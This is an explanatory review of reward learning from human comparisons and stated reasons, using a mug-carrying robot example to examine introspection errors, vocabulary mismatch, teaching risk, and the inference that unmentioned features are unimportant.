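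People may also know the real reason but withhold it. A robot's owner might dislike a path because the robot startled them, but say that the path was inefficient. It is hard to tell whether someone is withholding the real reason or doesn't know it. Latané and Darley, whose work Nisbett and Wilson discuss, found that people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present, and that they persistently denied that the others had influenced them. Shame could explain the denials. But people who only heard the experiments described also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference, so the participants may have believed what they said.

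Cash and Oppenheimer found a similar ambiguity when they gave some participants an overall grade for each school, from A+ to F. On average, the grade received 12% to 17% of the fitted weight, depending on the group, but participants reported giving it only 6% to 12%. They may have been reluctant to admit that they relied on someone else's verdict, or they may not have noticed. A designer might get more honest answers from embarrassed people by using a private questionnaire, but that can't help people who don't know what influenced them.

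A false belief about the world is different because it can affect the choice as well as the explanation. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) had 211 people help plan routes for an elf who wanted to reach a cookie without falling into a hole. The goal was the same for everyone, but some participants read that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery. They never saw the elf move, so they couldn't find out which was true. They gave feedback by choosing between routes, correcting a route, and placing obstacles that forced the elf to plan again.

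In all three formats, people who thought slipping was more likely gave feedback that favoured more cautious routes. The change in belief accounted for an average shift of 0.46 standard deviations. The instructions also had an effect that these beliefs didn't explain, so some participants may have picked up other cues about what to do. The experiment used a simple grid with a stark contrast between safe and dangerous ground, whereas most real misconceptions are probably subtler.

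Shaheen and colleagues didn't ask people which feature mattered, but the same problem would affect the answer. Suppose the mug's owner doesn't realise it has a tight lid, so they choose slow paths to avoid a spill and name speed as the reason. This correctly explains the choice, but the robot will learn that the owner dislikes speed, when they only want to keep the desk dry. The owner's choices will support the same conclusion, and the quickest remedy may be to tell them about the lid.

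### Whether giving a reason changes the next choice

A person who answers a feature query usually has more comparisons to make, and explaining one choice may influence the later choices. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to analyse why they liked or disliked several strawberry jams. These students' ratings then agreed less with experts' ratings than did those of students who had not analysed their reasons. The result suggests that looking for reasons can change a preference, perhaps towards qualities that are easy to put into words, although disagreeing with experts doesn't mean that the students were wrong about what they liked.

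Choice blindness can also have lasting effects. Wu cites experiments in which swapping the face people had chosen for another affected their later choices, and others in which secretly reversing their answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. These experiments changed what people believed they had chosen, so they don't isolate the effect of giving a reason. But they make it plausible that someone who has just explained a preference will try to choose consistently with it.

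This allows a less favorable reading of Basu's pilot, in which people answered comparisons more reliably when a feature query came with them. The query may have helped people think about what they wanted, or they may have named a feature and then stuck to it. If the mug's owner says "speed" by mistake and then picks slow paths to stay consistent, the choices will look very reliable and will confirm the wrong answer. A designer could test for this by asking a random half of users for their reasons and checking whether the two halves then choose different paths.

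## The view that human words fail to match the learner's features

Even a correct reason can teach the robot something false if the robot connects it to the wrong measurement. On this view, many answers that look like poor self-knowledge are translation errors, and better introspection wouldn't prevent them. The studies of homes by Morris's team fit this view, because people reported their weights accurately when the choices and the questions used the same labels. But translation errors can't explain why shoppers denied that a stocking's position had affected them.

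### One word for several features

Suppose the mug's owner compares two new paths. Path C keeps a steady 30 centimetres from the laptop. Path D stays 60 centimetres away for nine tenths of the time, then swings to within 5 centimetres. The owner picks C and explains that D came "too close", referring to the path's closest approach. But this robot measures only average distance, which is 30 centimetres for C and about 55 for D. By that measure, the owner chose the path nearer the laptop and gave distance as the reason. If the robot treats both the choice and the reason as accurate, it will infer that the owner wants the mug close to the laptop.

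The same confusion can arise with real feature sets. Basu and colleagues used seven driving features. One measures how near the car is to the centre of its lane, another how near it is to the edge of the road, and a third how well its heading lines up with the road. A passenger who complains that the car "drifts" could mean any of these three. The first two also fall off exponentially with distance, so a small move away from the centre of the lane changes the first feature more than an equal move farther out, and passengers may not judge drifting that way.

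### How rarely people choose the same word

The problem grows when people answer in their own words. *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) studied the words people spontaneously chose for things in five areas where they might use a computer. In every area, two people favoured the same term with a probability below 0.20.

The team had described its data in an earlier paper in The Bell System Technical Journal's *Human Factors and Behavioral Science* (1983). People named text corrections, everyday objects, second-hand goods and recipes, and the first words two people chose for the same thing matched between 7% and 18% of the time. Even when the same person described the same sort of text correction twice, they used the same verb only 34% of the time.

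A designer who labels each feature with the first word they think of should therefore expect most users to call it something else. Using the most popular word instead would have raised the match rate to between 15% and 36%, and storing the three most popular words would have raised it to between 37% and 67%. Synonyms also bring ambiguity. According to Brennan's *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (1996), Furnas's team found that two people who used the same term in an application with 25 commands meant the same command only 15% of the time.

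A robot can show its owner a list of features so that the owner does not have to find words for them, but the owner may not understand the labels as the designer meant them.

### One word with several meanings

Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, has measured how much people differ in applying a word. Balog, Radlinski and Karatzoglou (2021), in *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation*, define a *soft attribute* as a property that one item can have more of than another, but that isn't a verifiable fact everyone can agree on. They took 60 such attributes from real conversations about films. For an attribute such as "scary", raters sorted films they had seen, usually ten at a time, into those less scary than a reference film, about as scary, and more scary. This produced about 250,000 comparisons.

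Agreement scores ranged from 0.962 for "scary" to 0.766 for "overrated", with "romantic" at 0.885 and "original" at 0.808. The scores are high partly because the measure counts a tie as agreement with either side, and the published formula gives 0.5, not zero, when two raters contradict each other. Most pairs of films had only two raters, so random answers would score about 0.75. By this formula, raters gave opposite answers for roughly 8% of film pairs on "scary" and 47% on "overrated", close to the 50% expected from random answers.

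It is hard to predict which words will cause trouble. Balog and colleagues thought "funny" might mean slapstick to some people and peculiar characters to others, and were surprised when it scored 0.949. "Intense" scored 0.937, but "boring", which sounds like its opposite, scored only 0.791. A designer would have to test a word like "careful" to find out how much its meaning varies between households.

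Two people may define "predictable" the same way and still rank films differently because one of them has seen more plots of that kind. The agreement score doesn't distinguish this from disagreement about the word's meaning. A robot would need information about the person's experience in the first case and their personal definition of the word in the second.

### Missing features and nameless ones

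Sometimes the learner has no feature that corresponds to a person's word. Balog and colleagues studied 60 attributes, only 47% of which appeared in the Tag Genome, a widely used collection of film labels. *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems* (2022) found 36 of the same attributes with any frequency in another large set of film tags. A system restricted to either set would have no label for many of the attributes that viewers mention.

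If the robot's list of features leaves out the mug's tilt, an owner who cares about tilt might pick smoothness as the nearest option. A researcher comparing that answer with the owner's choices could easily conclude that the owner lacks insight, even though the true reason wasn't on the list. Allowing "something else" as an answer would at least keep the robot from adjusting the wrong weight.

Conversely, when a trained model finds the features, it may find one that affects people's choices but that nobody has a word for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, give the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game surprised expert players, and Hewitt and colleagues say nobody has yet worked out the general idea behind it.

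Using a familiar word for such a feature can mislead people too. Researchers at OpenAI found a single neural network unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues object that the name leads people to assume the unit measures what they mean by sentiment. Similarly, if a network learns a feature that roughly tracks smoothness, an owner who ticks "smoothness" may be endorsing something they never noticed.

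### How much a mismatch can cost

A mismatch does little harm if the robot misses only things the person hardly cares about. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) expressed this idea as a formula in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*. Their learner copies a teacher's demonstrations instead of asking feature queries, but its reward function is also a weighted sum of features. The learner sees only some of the teacher's features, or combinations of them.

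Let *w* be the list of true weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Let *A* be the matrix that converts the true features into what the learner sees. A change *v* in the features is invisible to the learner if *Av* = 0. The *teaching risk* is the most that an invisible change of length 1 can alter the true reward:

teaching risk = maximum of *w* · *v*, over all *v* with *Av* = 0 and length at most 1

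Suppose the mug's owner cares about two things, distance from the laptop with a weight of 0.6 and keeping the mug upright with a weight of 0.8, so that the squares of the weights sum to 1. The robot measures only distance, so it cannot detect a change in uprightness alone. The teaching risk is therefore 0.8, the weight on uprightness.

The owner now demonstrates a path that scores 0.9 for distance and 1 for uprightness, where each score is the feature's total along the path, scaled to between 0 and 1. The path's true reward is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.34. The robot matches the distance score, so by its own measurements it has copied the owner exactly, but it tips the mug over and gets a true reward of 0.54, which is 0.8 less than the owner's.

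Haug and colleagues proved a general limit on this loss:

loss < *ε* / *σ* + teaching risk × *D*

Here *ε* is a limit on how far the learner's behaviour differs from the teacher's on the features the learner observes. *σ* corrects for how much the learner's features shrink such differences. *D* is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two possible behaviours. The proof splits the difference between teacher and learner into a part the learner can observe and a part it can't. The first part adds at most *ε*/*σ* to the loss. The second has a length of at most *D*, and each unit of that length adds at most the teaching risk.

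In the mug example, *ε* can be as close to zero as one likes. If every combination of scores is possible, *D* is the diagonal of a square with sides of 1, or about 1.41, and the limit is about 1.13. The actual loss is smaller because the two paths differ only in uprightness, by 1 rather than 1.41.

The risk depends on the person as well as on the robot:

| What the robot measures | Owner with weights 0.6 and 0.8 | Owner who cares only about distance |
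|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 0.80 | 0 |
| Uprightness only | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| An equal blend of the two | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Both separately | 0 | 0 |

The blend resembles a vague word such as "careful". It serves the first owner well because they care almost equally about both things. It is a poor substitute for the second owner because the robot may give up distance to keep the mug upright without detecting a difference.

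The table also shows why the formula is hard to use in a home. Calculating the risk requires the true weights, which the robot is trying to learn. Haug and colleagues assume that the teacher knows these weights and also knows which features the learner sees. A designer could still calculate the risk for a range of plausible owners and add a sensor if the risk was high for many of them.

Even a perfect demonstration can mislead a learner with the wrong features. In an example from Haug and colleagues, an agent moves along a row of five squares worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can only tell whether the agent is on the middle square. The learner cannot distinguish a teacher who heads right and stays on the two best squares from one who heads left and stays on the two worst. A teacher who alternates between the middle square and the one to its right earns less reward, but limits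 how badly the learner can go wrong. Haug and colleagues also proved, under a technical assumption about the range of possible behaviours, that whenever the teaching risk is above zero, the truly best behaviour is suboptimal under every reward function the learner can express.

In simulations on grids with 100 true features, the learner's results varied less as the teaching risk fell. The limit on the loss was generally too pessimistic, and learners often did well despite a high risk. Haug and colleagues then let the teacher add features one at a time, each time choosing the one that would reduce the risk most. This worked much better than adding features at random, and nearly as well as a far slower method that simulated the learner's progress with each candidate feature.

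### Working out what the person meant

The easiest remedy is to get the person to say more. In the 1983 paper, 337 students described everyday objects without naming them, using about eight words on average. Another 25 people read some of the descriptions and, without a list of possible answers, guessed the object correctly about 80% of the time. Two students' first words for the same object matched only 12% of the time. A person who reads a whole description can therefore work out far more than a program that looks up one word, but these readers still got about one object in five wrong, even though the objects were familiar things such as a motorcycle.

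Designers can use a language model to translate people's words into the learner's features, as Peng and colleagues did with GPT-4 for descriptions of mushrooms. Such a model can identify "kept its distance" and "safe clearance" as probable synonyms. But if an owner says only "too close", knowledge of synonyms won't reveal whether that owner meant average distance or closest approach. A translation can be sensible and still be wrong, so a designer who wants the error rate has to compare the model's translations with what people say they meant.

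The robot could instead ask, "By 'careful', do you mean farther from the laptop?" Brennan describes two experiments in which people questioned a database in their own words. When the system asked whether by "college" they meant "school", they used its word at the next opportunity 94% of the time in typed exchanges and 88% in spoken ones. When it used its own word in a reply without asking, they switched 37% of the time in typed exchanges and 58% in spoken ones. People also settle on shared terms during a conversation, so a household robot may only need to learn the vocabulary of the few people who talk to it.

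Adopting a word is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Brennan mentions a proposal that people use a computer's terms because they expect it to be inflexible and want to avoid errors. In the database, "school" and "college" referred to the same thing, so switching words lost no meaning, but an owner who accepts "farther from the laptop" as close enough to "careful" may give up part of what they meant. A better check would be to show the owner two paths that differ only in distance from the laptop and ask which is more careful, because the owner could then disagree without finding another word.

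### Teaching the learner a new feature

If the robot has no suitable feature, it may be able to learn one. Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022), in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, built a system that learns a named concept from labelled examples. They tested it in a simplified version of the game Minecraft, where an agent had to deliver a ladder. It could make one from planks or repair a broken one kept in a storage area. The user wanted it to stay out of that area, but the agent had no such concept. In the simplest version, it learned the concept as follows:

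1. The user names the concept and relates it to one that the agent already has. Here, the agent must be in the storage area just before it picks up the broken ladder.
2. The agent moves at random until it picks up the broken ladder, and saves the moment before as an example of being in the storage area.
3. It takes short random walks from such examples, because nearby moments are likely to be examples too, and asks the user to label them. It also asks about moments chosen at random, most of which will be outside the area.
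4. From 100 positive and 200 negative examples, it trains a classifier that recognises the storage area in an image.
5. It adds a large penalty to the reward whenever the classifier detects the area, and learns the task with the new reward.

The agent then delivered the ladder on all ten maps and never entered the storage area. An agent trained on the original reward entered it every time, because Soni and colleagues had designed that reward to make it do so. The system needed 303 to 382 labels, which is a lot to ask of a robot's owner, and the number depended on how many steps separated the new concept from a known one.

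The labels came from a simulated user who never made a mistake, and they covered a yes-or-no concept, being in a storage area. An owner might label the same path "careful" one day and not the next, because carefulness is a matter of degree. Soni and colleagues also keep each new concept for future users, which spreads the labeling work among them. This makes sense for a storage area, but someone else's idea of "careful" could be as unreliable a guide as their idea of "overrated".

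Demonstration works better for features that vary by degree. Bobu, Wiggert and their colleagues let people teach a feature by guiding the robot's arm. To teach distance from a laptop, a person would start with the arm above the laptop and move it steadily away. The robot trains a neural network whose output falls along the route, and can then learn a weight for the new feature in the usual way. The person doesn't need a word for the feature, but they do need to know which feature to teach and avoid changing anything else along the route. If the arm also drops as it moves away, the robot might learn height instead.

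### Coining words for the learner's features

Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words for concepts that people and machines don't share. They add a word to a language model's vocabulary, along with the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. They then train the model on prompts that contain the word, each paired with a preferred and a rejected response, until the word steers the model towards the preferred kind. Training changes only the new word's numbers, so the model behaves as before whenever the word is absent.

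The researchers first taught Google's model Gemma two new words, each for a human concept. One made the model far more likely to follow requests for long answers, which it had never done in their test without the word. The other made its answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the ordinary model favoured 5 and 7 so strongly that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right one. With the new word, it needed far fewer guesses to find the number.

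The third experiment is closer to the problem of features that have no human name. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own responses, then trained a new word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" this word, Gemma wrote an effusive one, and when asked for the reverse, it refused to give a recipe. On average, it scored the first kind of response at 3.8 out of 5 and the second at 3.2. So people can learn something about which responses the model scores highly by using the word and reading the results.

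A model can sometimes also describe its new word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers trained a word to make a model give incorrect answers, and the model's description of the word conveyed this. Some questions did not produce a useful description, so the researchers asked the model many questions and had another model, Gemini, summarise the replies.

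Hewitt and colleagues accept that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, given enough words. They want short names because people can reuse them and combine them with other words. For a feature query, a one-sentence description or a few pairs of example paths might work as well as a short name, provided the owner can tell what the examples have in common. In chess, researchers extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters. But all four had won world titles, and a household robot's owner is unlikely to have similar expertise in judging how it moves.

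## Whether a feature nobody mentions can be treated as unimportant

A robot that understands every word of an answer still has to decide how to treat the features the answer leaves out. If the mug's owner says only "the speed", the robot could conclude that the laptop and the smoothness made no difference. That conclusion would be very useful if true, because a robot may measure dozens of features and a person rarely names more than a few.

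Peng and colleagues built their method on the inference that a feature nobody mentions is unimportant. They argue that people mention what matters when they describe their choices to a learner, because they are trying to teach it. By this reasoning, someone who says they prefer a mushroom for its colour and shape also reveals that its weight is unimportant.

### Turning silence into training data

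The method asks which mushroom the person prefers, and also which has the better colour, the better size and so on. The learner then looks for the weights with the lowest *loss*, a number that is higher the worse the weights predict the person's answers:

loss = (1 − *m*) × comparison loss + *m* × feature loss

The comparison loss is the sum, over all comparisons, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the person's choice. The feature loss does the same for the questions about single features, using only that feature's part of the reward. *m* sets the balance between the two losses, and Peng and colleagues got the best results with 0.5. If the mug's owner preferred path A's distance from the laptop, path A's smoothness and path B's speed, the robot would learn from this one pair of paths that all three weights are positive, but not how large they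 are.

The method also asks people to describe which features mattered to their choice, and this is where silence comes in. If the unmentioned features are irrelevant, exchanging their values between the two options should not change which one the person prefers. The program therefore makes these exchanges itself:

1. A person compares a mushroom that scores 0 and 1 on two features with one that scores 10 and 2, and prefers the mushroom with 0 and 1.
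2. They say that only the first feature mattered, perhaps because it measures poison.
3. The program swaps the values of the other feature, which gives one mushroom with 0 and 2 and another with 10 and 1.
4. It adds this pair to the training data and records that the person prefers the mushroom with 0 and 2, although nobody asked them.

With more features, the program makes a new pair for every combination of unmentioned ones. If a person names two of six features, four are unmentioned, so that single answer yields 15 extra pairs.

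### Mushrooms and flights

Peng and colleagues first tried the method on simulated people who always answered correctly and named exactly the features that mattered. Each mushroom had six features, such as texture and smell, with three possible values each. The swaps and the questions about single features each helped the program learn an accurate reward function from fewer comparisons, and using both worked best. The gain was largest when only one of the six features mattered, since the program could then rule out the other five at once.

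For a second task, Peng and colleagues used flight descriptions written by real people. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) had collected the descriptions for *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* by pairing online workers in a game where one player told the other which of three flights to book. Peng and colleagues sampled 20 reward functions from this game and had GPT-4 infer from each description which of eight flight features mattered. Again, the program learned faster than it did from comparisons alone.

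In one study, 36 people each answered 30 questions about mushrooms. Twelve only compared mushrooms, 12 also compared individual features, and 12 did both and described what mattered. The answers with descriptions produced the most accurate reward functions. The people who gave descriptions did not report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms, but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

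However, none of these people were describing their own preferences. Peng and colleagues gave each participant reward functions, taught them to calculate a mushroom's tastiness, and let them consult the weights while they answered. Lin and colleagues also told their players which preferences to convey. People are unlikely to forget a reason that is written down in front of them, so these results are weak evidence about people who have to work out their own reasons.

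### What people leave out

People forget many of their own reasons, even for decisions that matter to them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to list every objective relevant to a major decision. The students then ticked the objectives relevant to them on a master list of about 30, and marked which of these they had already listed.

| | Choosing a business school (62 students) | Choosing a business school (70 executive students) | Choosing an internship (28 students) |
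|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Ticked objectives they had listed themselves | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Students who missed one of their own top five | 71% | 79% | Not reported |
| Students who missed their most important objective | 10% | 35% | Not reported |

The students choosing an internship listed fewer than half of the objectives they later ticked, even though they were making the decision at the time, had a week to think, received a reminder halfway through, and were free to consult other people. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed.

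A master list might also persuade people that they care about things they had never considered. Bond and colleagues doubt that students ticked extra items to look thorough, because the students answered anonymously and rated many of the objectives they had missed as highly important. When the researchers added an objective to the list that no student had mentioned, its average rating was only 2.9. Some items on the list overlap, such as "Enhances my resume" and "Improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers", but students could match one of their own entries to both. Bond and colleagues think students matched entries generously, which would make the students' own lists look more complete than they were.

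These rates probably overstate how much people would leave out of a feature answer. The students had to recall everything that mattered to a large decision, whereas the mug's owner is looking at two paths whose differences may serve as reminders. If the owner sees "distance from laptop" on a list and leaves it unticked, that is better evidence that it doesn't matter to them than if they never mention it in a free description. If the question allows only one answer, as Basu's does, leaving out the other features shows at most that they mattered less than the one named.

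Still, a person's failure to mention a feature can be weak evidence that it is unimportant. Suppose a feature is as likely to matter as not, and people mention 45% of the features that matter and none of the others. If someone doesn't mention the feature, the probability that it matters drops from 50% to about 35%. If people mentioned 90% of the features that matter, it would drop to about 9%. The swaps assume that this probability is zero.

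### Two wrong labels out of three

In the mug example, the owner chooses path A and names only speed, although distance from the laptop decided the choice. The program takes the laptop and smoothness to be irrelevant and creates three new pairs. Swapping a feature's values reverses the sign of its contribution:

| Features swapped | Laptop | Smoothness | Speed | A's true advantage | Is the label "A" right? |
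|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the owner's real choice) | +1.2 | +0.2 | −0.5 | +0.9 | Yes |
| Smoothness | +1.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Yes |
| Laptop | −1.2 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | No |
| Both | −1.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −1.9 | No |

Two of the three new labels are wrong. The owner would pick path A only 18% of the time if the laptop distances were swapped, and 13% of the time if both features were swapped, yet the program records A as the preferred path in both cases. Path A is now farther from the laptop in two of the four pairs and closer in the other two, so the laptop weight that best fits these pairs is zero. The same is true of the weight for smoothness. The only consistent pattern in the labels is a preference for the slower path, so the robot learns to favor slower paths.

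This can happen even if the owner says nothing false. Smoothness did favour path A, but if the owner names only smoothness, two of the three new labels are still wrong. If they name the laptop, all three are right, but the new pairs still suggest that speed has a weight of zero, when its true weight is 0.5. The robot would need other comparisons to learn that the owner likes speed.

If a person leaves *n* features unmentioned, the program creates 2ⁿ − 1 new pairs. It swaps each feature in 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them, so omitting one decisive feature can corrupt that many labels. With five unmentioned features, 16 of the 31 labels could be wrong, though some may still be right if the other features outweigh the omitted one. There are also 31 invented pairs for one real choice, so the robot may not learn much from the owner's actual choices unless the designer gives them extra weight. The questions about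 single features offer some protection, because an owner who says that path A had the better distance from the laptop raises the weight on that feature again.

### Assuming irrelevance only for the pair at hand

Peng and colleagues were aware that a feature someone does not mention might never matter to that person, in which case the program could give it any value. But the feature might be unimportant only in this comparison, in which case the program should only swap the two values it has seen. They made the second, more cautious assumption.

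This caution prevents some mistakes. In the earlier example, both paths pass the laptop at the same distance. If the owner picks path B and correctly names speed, swapping the two equal distances changes nothing, so not mentioning the laptop does no harm. A program that could choose any value might move path B closer to the laptop by 0.4. Path A would then be better by 0.9, but the program would still label B as the preferred path.

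But the swaps in the table already follow the cautious rule, since they use only the values of the two paths that the owner saw. Two labels are still wrong because the laptop mattered in that comparison. Limiting the assumption to the pair being compared helps when people correctly say what decided their choice but don't mention other things they care about, not when they leave out the feature that decided it.

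### What a listener can infer

People draw conclusions from what others leave unsaid, but only when they think the speaker knows enough. In an experiment in *Knowledge and Implicature* (Goodman and Stuhlmüller, 2013), 50 people read short stories. In one, Laura has received three letters and says that some of them contain cheques. When she had opened all three, readers concluded that not all of them contained cheques, since she would otherwise have said so. When she had looked at only one or two, they did not draw that conclusion.

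In a second experiment, Laura had looked at two of three letters and said that one contained a cheque. Readers largely ruled out three cheques but not two, because the letter she hadn't seen could also contain one. A robot that reasoned the same way would treat the owner's silence about the laptop as informative only if the owner had considered the laptop. The studies by Bond and colleagues suggest that people often haven't considered everything that matters to them.

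Silence can also depend on what the speaker is trying to achieve. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, who devised the original mushroom task, simulated a speaker who wants a learner to pick good mushrooms over its next *H* choices. The speaker values each possible remark as follows:

value = (1/*H*) × benefit for the current choice + (1 − 1/*H*) × average benefit for later choices

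The speaker steered the learner towards a spotted red mushroom when it had few choices to make, but described how good green mushrooms were when it had many. Greenness made no difference to the mushrooms on offer, but it mattered most for later ones. A learner that took the speaker's earlier silence about green to mean it was unimportant would have ignored the most important feature. Sumers and colleagues therefore have their learner infer both the speaker's preferences and how far ahead the speaker is thinking.

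The flight descriptions have the same problem. Lin and colleagues quote requests such as "one stop that is short", which picks out a flight but conveys only part of what the player had to communicate. Someone who asks for "the JetBlue flight" when it is expensive may still prefer cheap flights, all else being equal. Their model assumes that people choose their words partly to pick out a flight and partly to describe their preferences, so it leaves the person's preference about price uncertain. It was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated the words only as a way of picking out a flight.

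If a robot doesn't know whether its owner is deliberately teaching it, it has a reason to assume they aren't. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of someone who walks on the pavement beside some grass. A robot that expects to be taught infers that the grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have stepped on it to show it was allowed. If the person was just walking, that inference is far too strong.

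Milli and Dragan prove that a robot never does better by mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher than by mistaking a teacher for an ordinary person. With an ordinary person, no robot does better than one that expects an ordinary person, and that robot does at least as well if the person starts teaching. The result covers any task in which the person and the robot share a goal, provided the robot responds as well as possible to the person it expects and teaching doesn't make things worse.

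A test using data from 60 people who had moved around a grid of safe and dangerous tiles compared a robot that expected to be taught with one that didn't. Even when people were trying to teach, the robot that expected teaching was slightly less accurate, though the difference was not significant. These people taught by moving rather than explaining, but treating unmentioned features as irrelevant also assumes that people teach the way the learner expects.

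### Gentler ways to use silence

When a person doesn't mention a feature, the robot can treat that as some evidence, but not proof, that the feature is unimportant. Hwang and colleagues taught a robot arm with the reason "the cube is larger" and compared two rules. The strict rule pushes the part of the reward that doesn't come from the stated reason to be equal for both options. The looser rule only pushes the stated reason to favour the chosen option by more than everything else does.

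If the mug's owner correctly names the laptop, the looser rule holds, because the laptop favours path A by 1.2 and the other features together count against it by only 0.3. The strict rule is slightly wrong, since it treats that 0.3 as zero. If the owner names speed, both rules are badly wrong, because speed counts against path A and the other features favour it by 1.4. The looser rule therefore works when the owner leaves out minor features, but not when they leave out the decisive one.

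On the cube-picking task with swapped colours, where size was always the reason, the strict rule reached 82% accuracy and the looser rule 63%. The looser rule did better on two other tasks, where several reasons were possible and the misleading cue was the background colour. It reached 79% and 90%, compared with 71% and 76% for the strict rule.

In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) tested a similar compromise on a robot arm that carries a coffee mug past a laptop. A language model read instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop" and marked which of the robot's 19 measurements were relevant. One version of the learner deleted all the others. Another kept them but was penalized whenever a random change to one of them altered the reward.

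When the marks were correct, the deletion and penalty versions both beat a learner without marks. When the marks came from the language model and contained errors, deletion worked poorly, especially with more demonstrations, while the penalty version stayed ahead. A penalty lets the demonstrations override a wrong mark. The simulated instructions were based on the true preferences, though, so this experiment mainly tested the language model's mistakes rather than a person's forgetfulness. A designer can also start from a prior that keeps some weight on features nobody has named.

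### Asking what else mattered

The robot could also try to get a more complete answer. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), 295 business students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for choosing an internship and then received one of six prompts to add more. Five of the prompts began with a warning that people usually list fewer than half of their significant objectives at first, and that the ones they miss are just as important.

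| Prompt | Objectives added, on average |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 |
| Warning | 2.77 |
| Warning, and add at least three | 3.08 |
| Warning, with four categories to consider | 3.56 |
| Warning, and add at least six | 3.90 |
| Warning, and add at least nine | 4.87 |

Only a fifth of the students who were asked "anything else?" added anything. The warning made a large difference, and students rated the added objectives as highly as their original ones. A robot could tell its owner that most people leave out something important before asking what else made path A better. It should be careful about asking for a set number of reasons, because people easily come up with reasons that had no influence on them, as the stocking shoppers did.

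Giving people examples may make them overlook more. In another of the 2010 studies, students who saw four sample objectives before they started later recognised 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who saw none. Memory researchers have found that seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall, so a question that mentions "things like speed or smoothness" could make the owner less likely to think of the laptop.

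Bond and colleagues also found that people tend to list several objectives of one kind and miss other kinds altogether. An owner who is thinking about how the robot moves may name speed and smoothness without considering what is on the desk. Asking separately about nearby objects might help, although the evidence for prompting people with categories is mixed. Categories helped doctoral students who were adding to an existing list of dissertation objectives, but students who had categories from the start missed as many objectives as those without them.

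The most direct approach is to ask people which features made no difference. Peng and colleagues decided against this because they thought the question was redundant and there might be too many features to go through. With only three features, answering would take a few seconds, and an owner who sees "distance from laptop" on the screen would at least be reminded of it. The owner's answer could still be wrong, as the stocking shoppers' denials were.

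## Whether comparison data can expose a wrong feature answer

When the mug's owner names speed, the robot can compare that answer with the owner's choices. Someone who really dislikes speed should keep picking the slower path even when the paths are otherwise alike. Whether the choices reveal a mistake depends mostly on which paths the robot has shown, and a robot that plans which paths to compare can often catch one.

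### Checking one wrong answer

The owner, whose true weights are 3 for the laptop, 1 for smoothness and 0.5 for speed, picks path A and wrongly names speed. Suppose the robot's only other hypothesis is a person with weights of 0.5, 1 and −3, who cares little about the laptop and strongly dislikes speed. The robot starts with equal probability on each hypothesis and uses Basu's formula for feature answers with a coefficient of 2.

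| What the owner does | Probability under the true weights | Probability under a strong dislike of speed | Odds so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks path A | 0.71 | 0.97 | 1.4 to 1 for the dislike |
| Names speed | 0.18 | 0.99 | 7.6 to 1 for the dislike |
| Picks the faster of two paths that differ only in speed, by 2 units | 0.73 | 0.002 | 39 to 1 for the true weights |

The choice of path A reveals little, because both kinds of person would probably make it. The wrong feature answer causes most of the system's error. The extra pair then corrects the error, because picking the faster path favours the true weights by about 296 to 1.

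The owner likes speed only a little, though, and would pick the slower path 27% of the time. That choice would raise the odds that the owner dislikes speed to 28 to 1. If the robot then showed a second such pair and the owner picked the faster path, the odds would shift back to favor the true weights by about 10 to 1. The robot should therefore ask more than once before it relies on the result.

A milder rival is harder to rule out. The person in earlier examples who ignored the laptop and had a weight of −0.7 on speed would pick the faster path 20% of the time. After the wrong answer, the odds are 3.5 to 1 in favour of that person, and one choice of the faster path only brings them back to roughly even. If the two paths differed by 4 units of speed instead of 2, the same choice would favour the true weights by 15 to 1. A test pair should therefore differ as much as possible on the named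 feature.

### What a single-feature pair can and can't test

When two paths differ only in speed, the owner's choice between them shows whether they want more speed or less. That is enough to expose the answer "speed", because an owner who picked the slower path and gave speed as the reason must have wanted less.

A test on smoothness would not expose the answer "smoothness", because the owner does prefer smooth paths and would probably pass, although the laptop decided their choice. To check whether smoothness was decisive, the robot could show the original pair again with the difference in smoothness removed. But the probability of choosing A would only fall from 0.71 to 0.67, and the robot would need well over a thousand answers to each version to detect this change reliably. In practice, the robot has to estimate all the weights from many different pairs and calculate each feature's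 contribution to the choice.

Even exact weights would not show why the owner picked path B on one occasion, because the formula treats such occasional picks as chance. The slow path may have appealed to the owner that morning, so the robot can conclude that an answer is improbable but can't prove it false.

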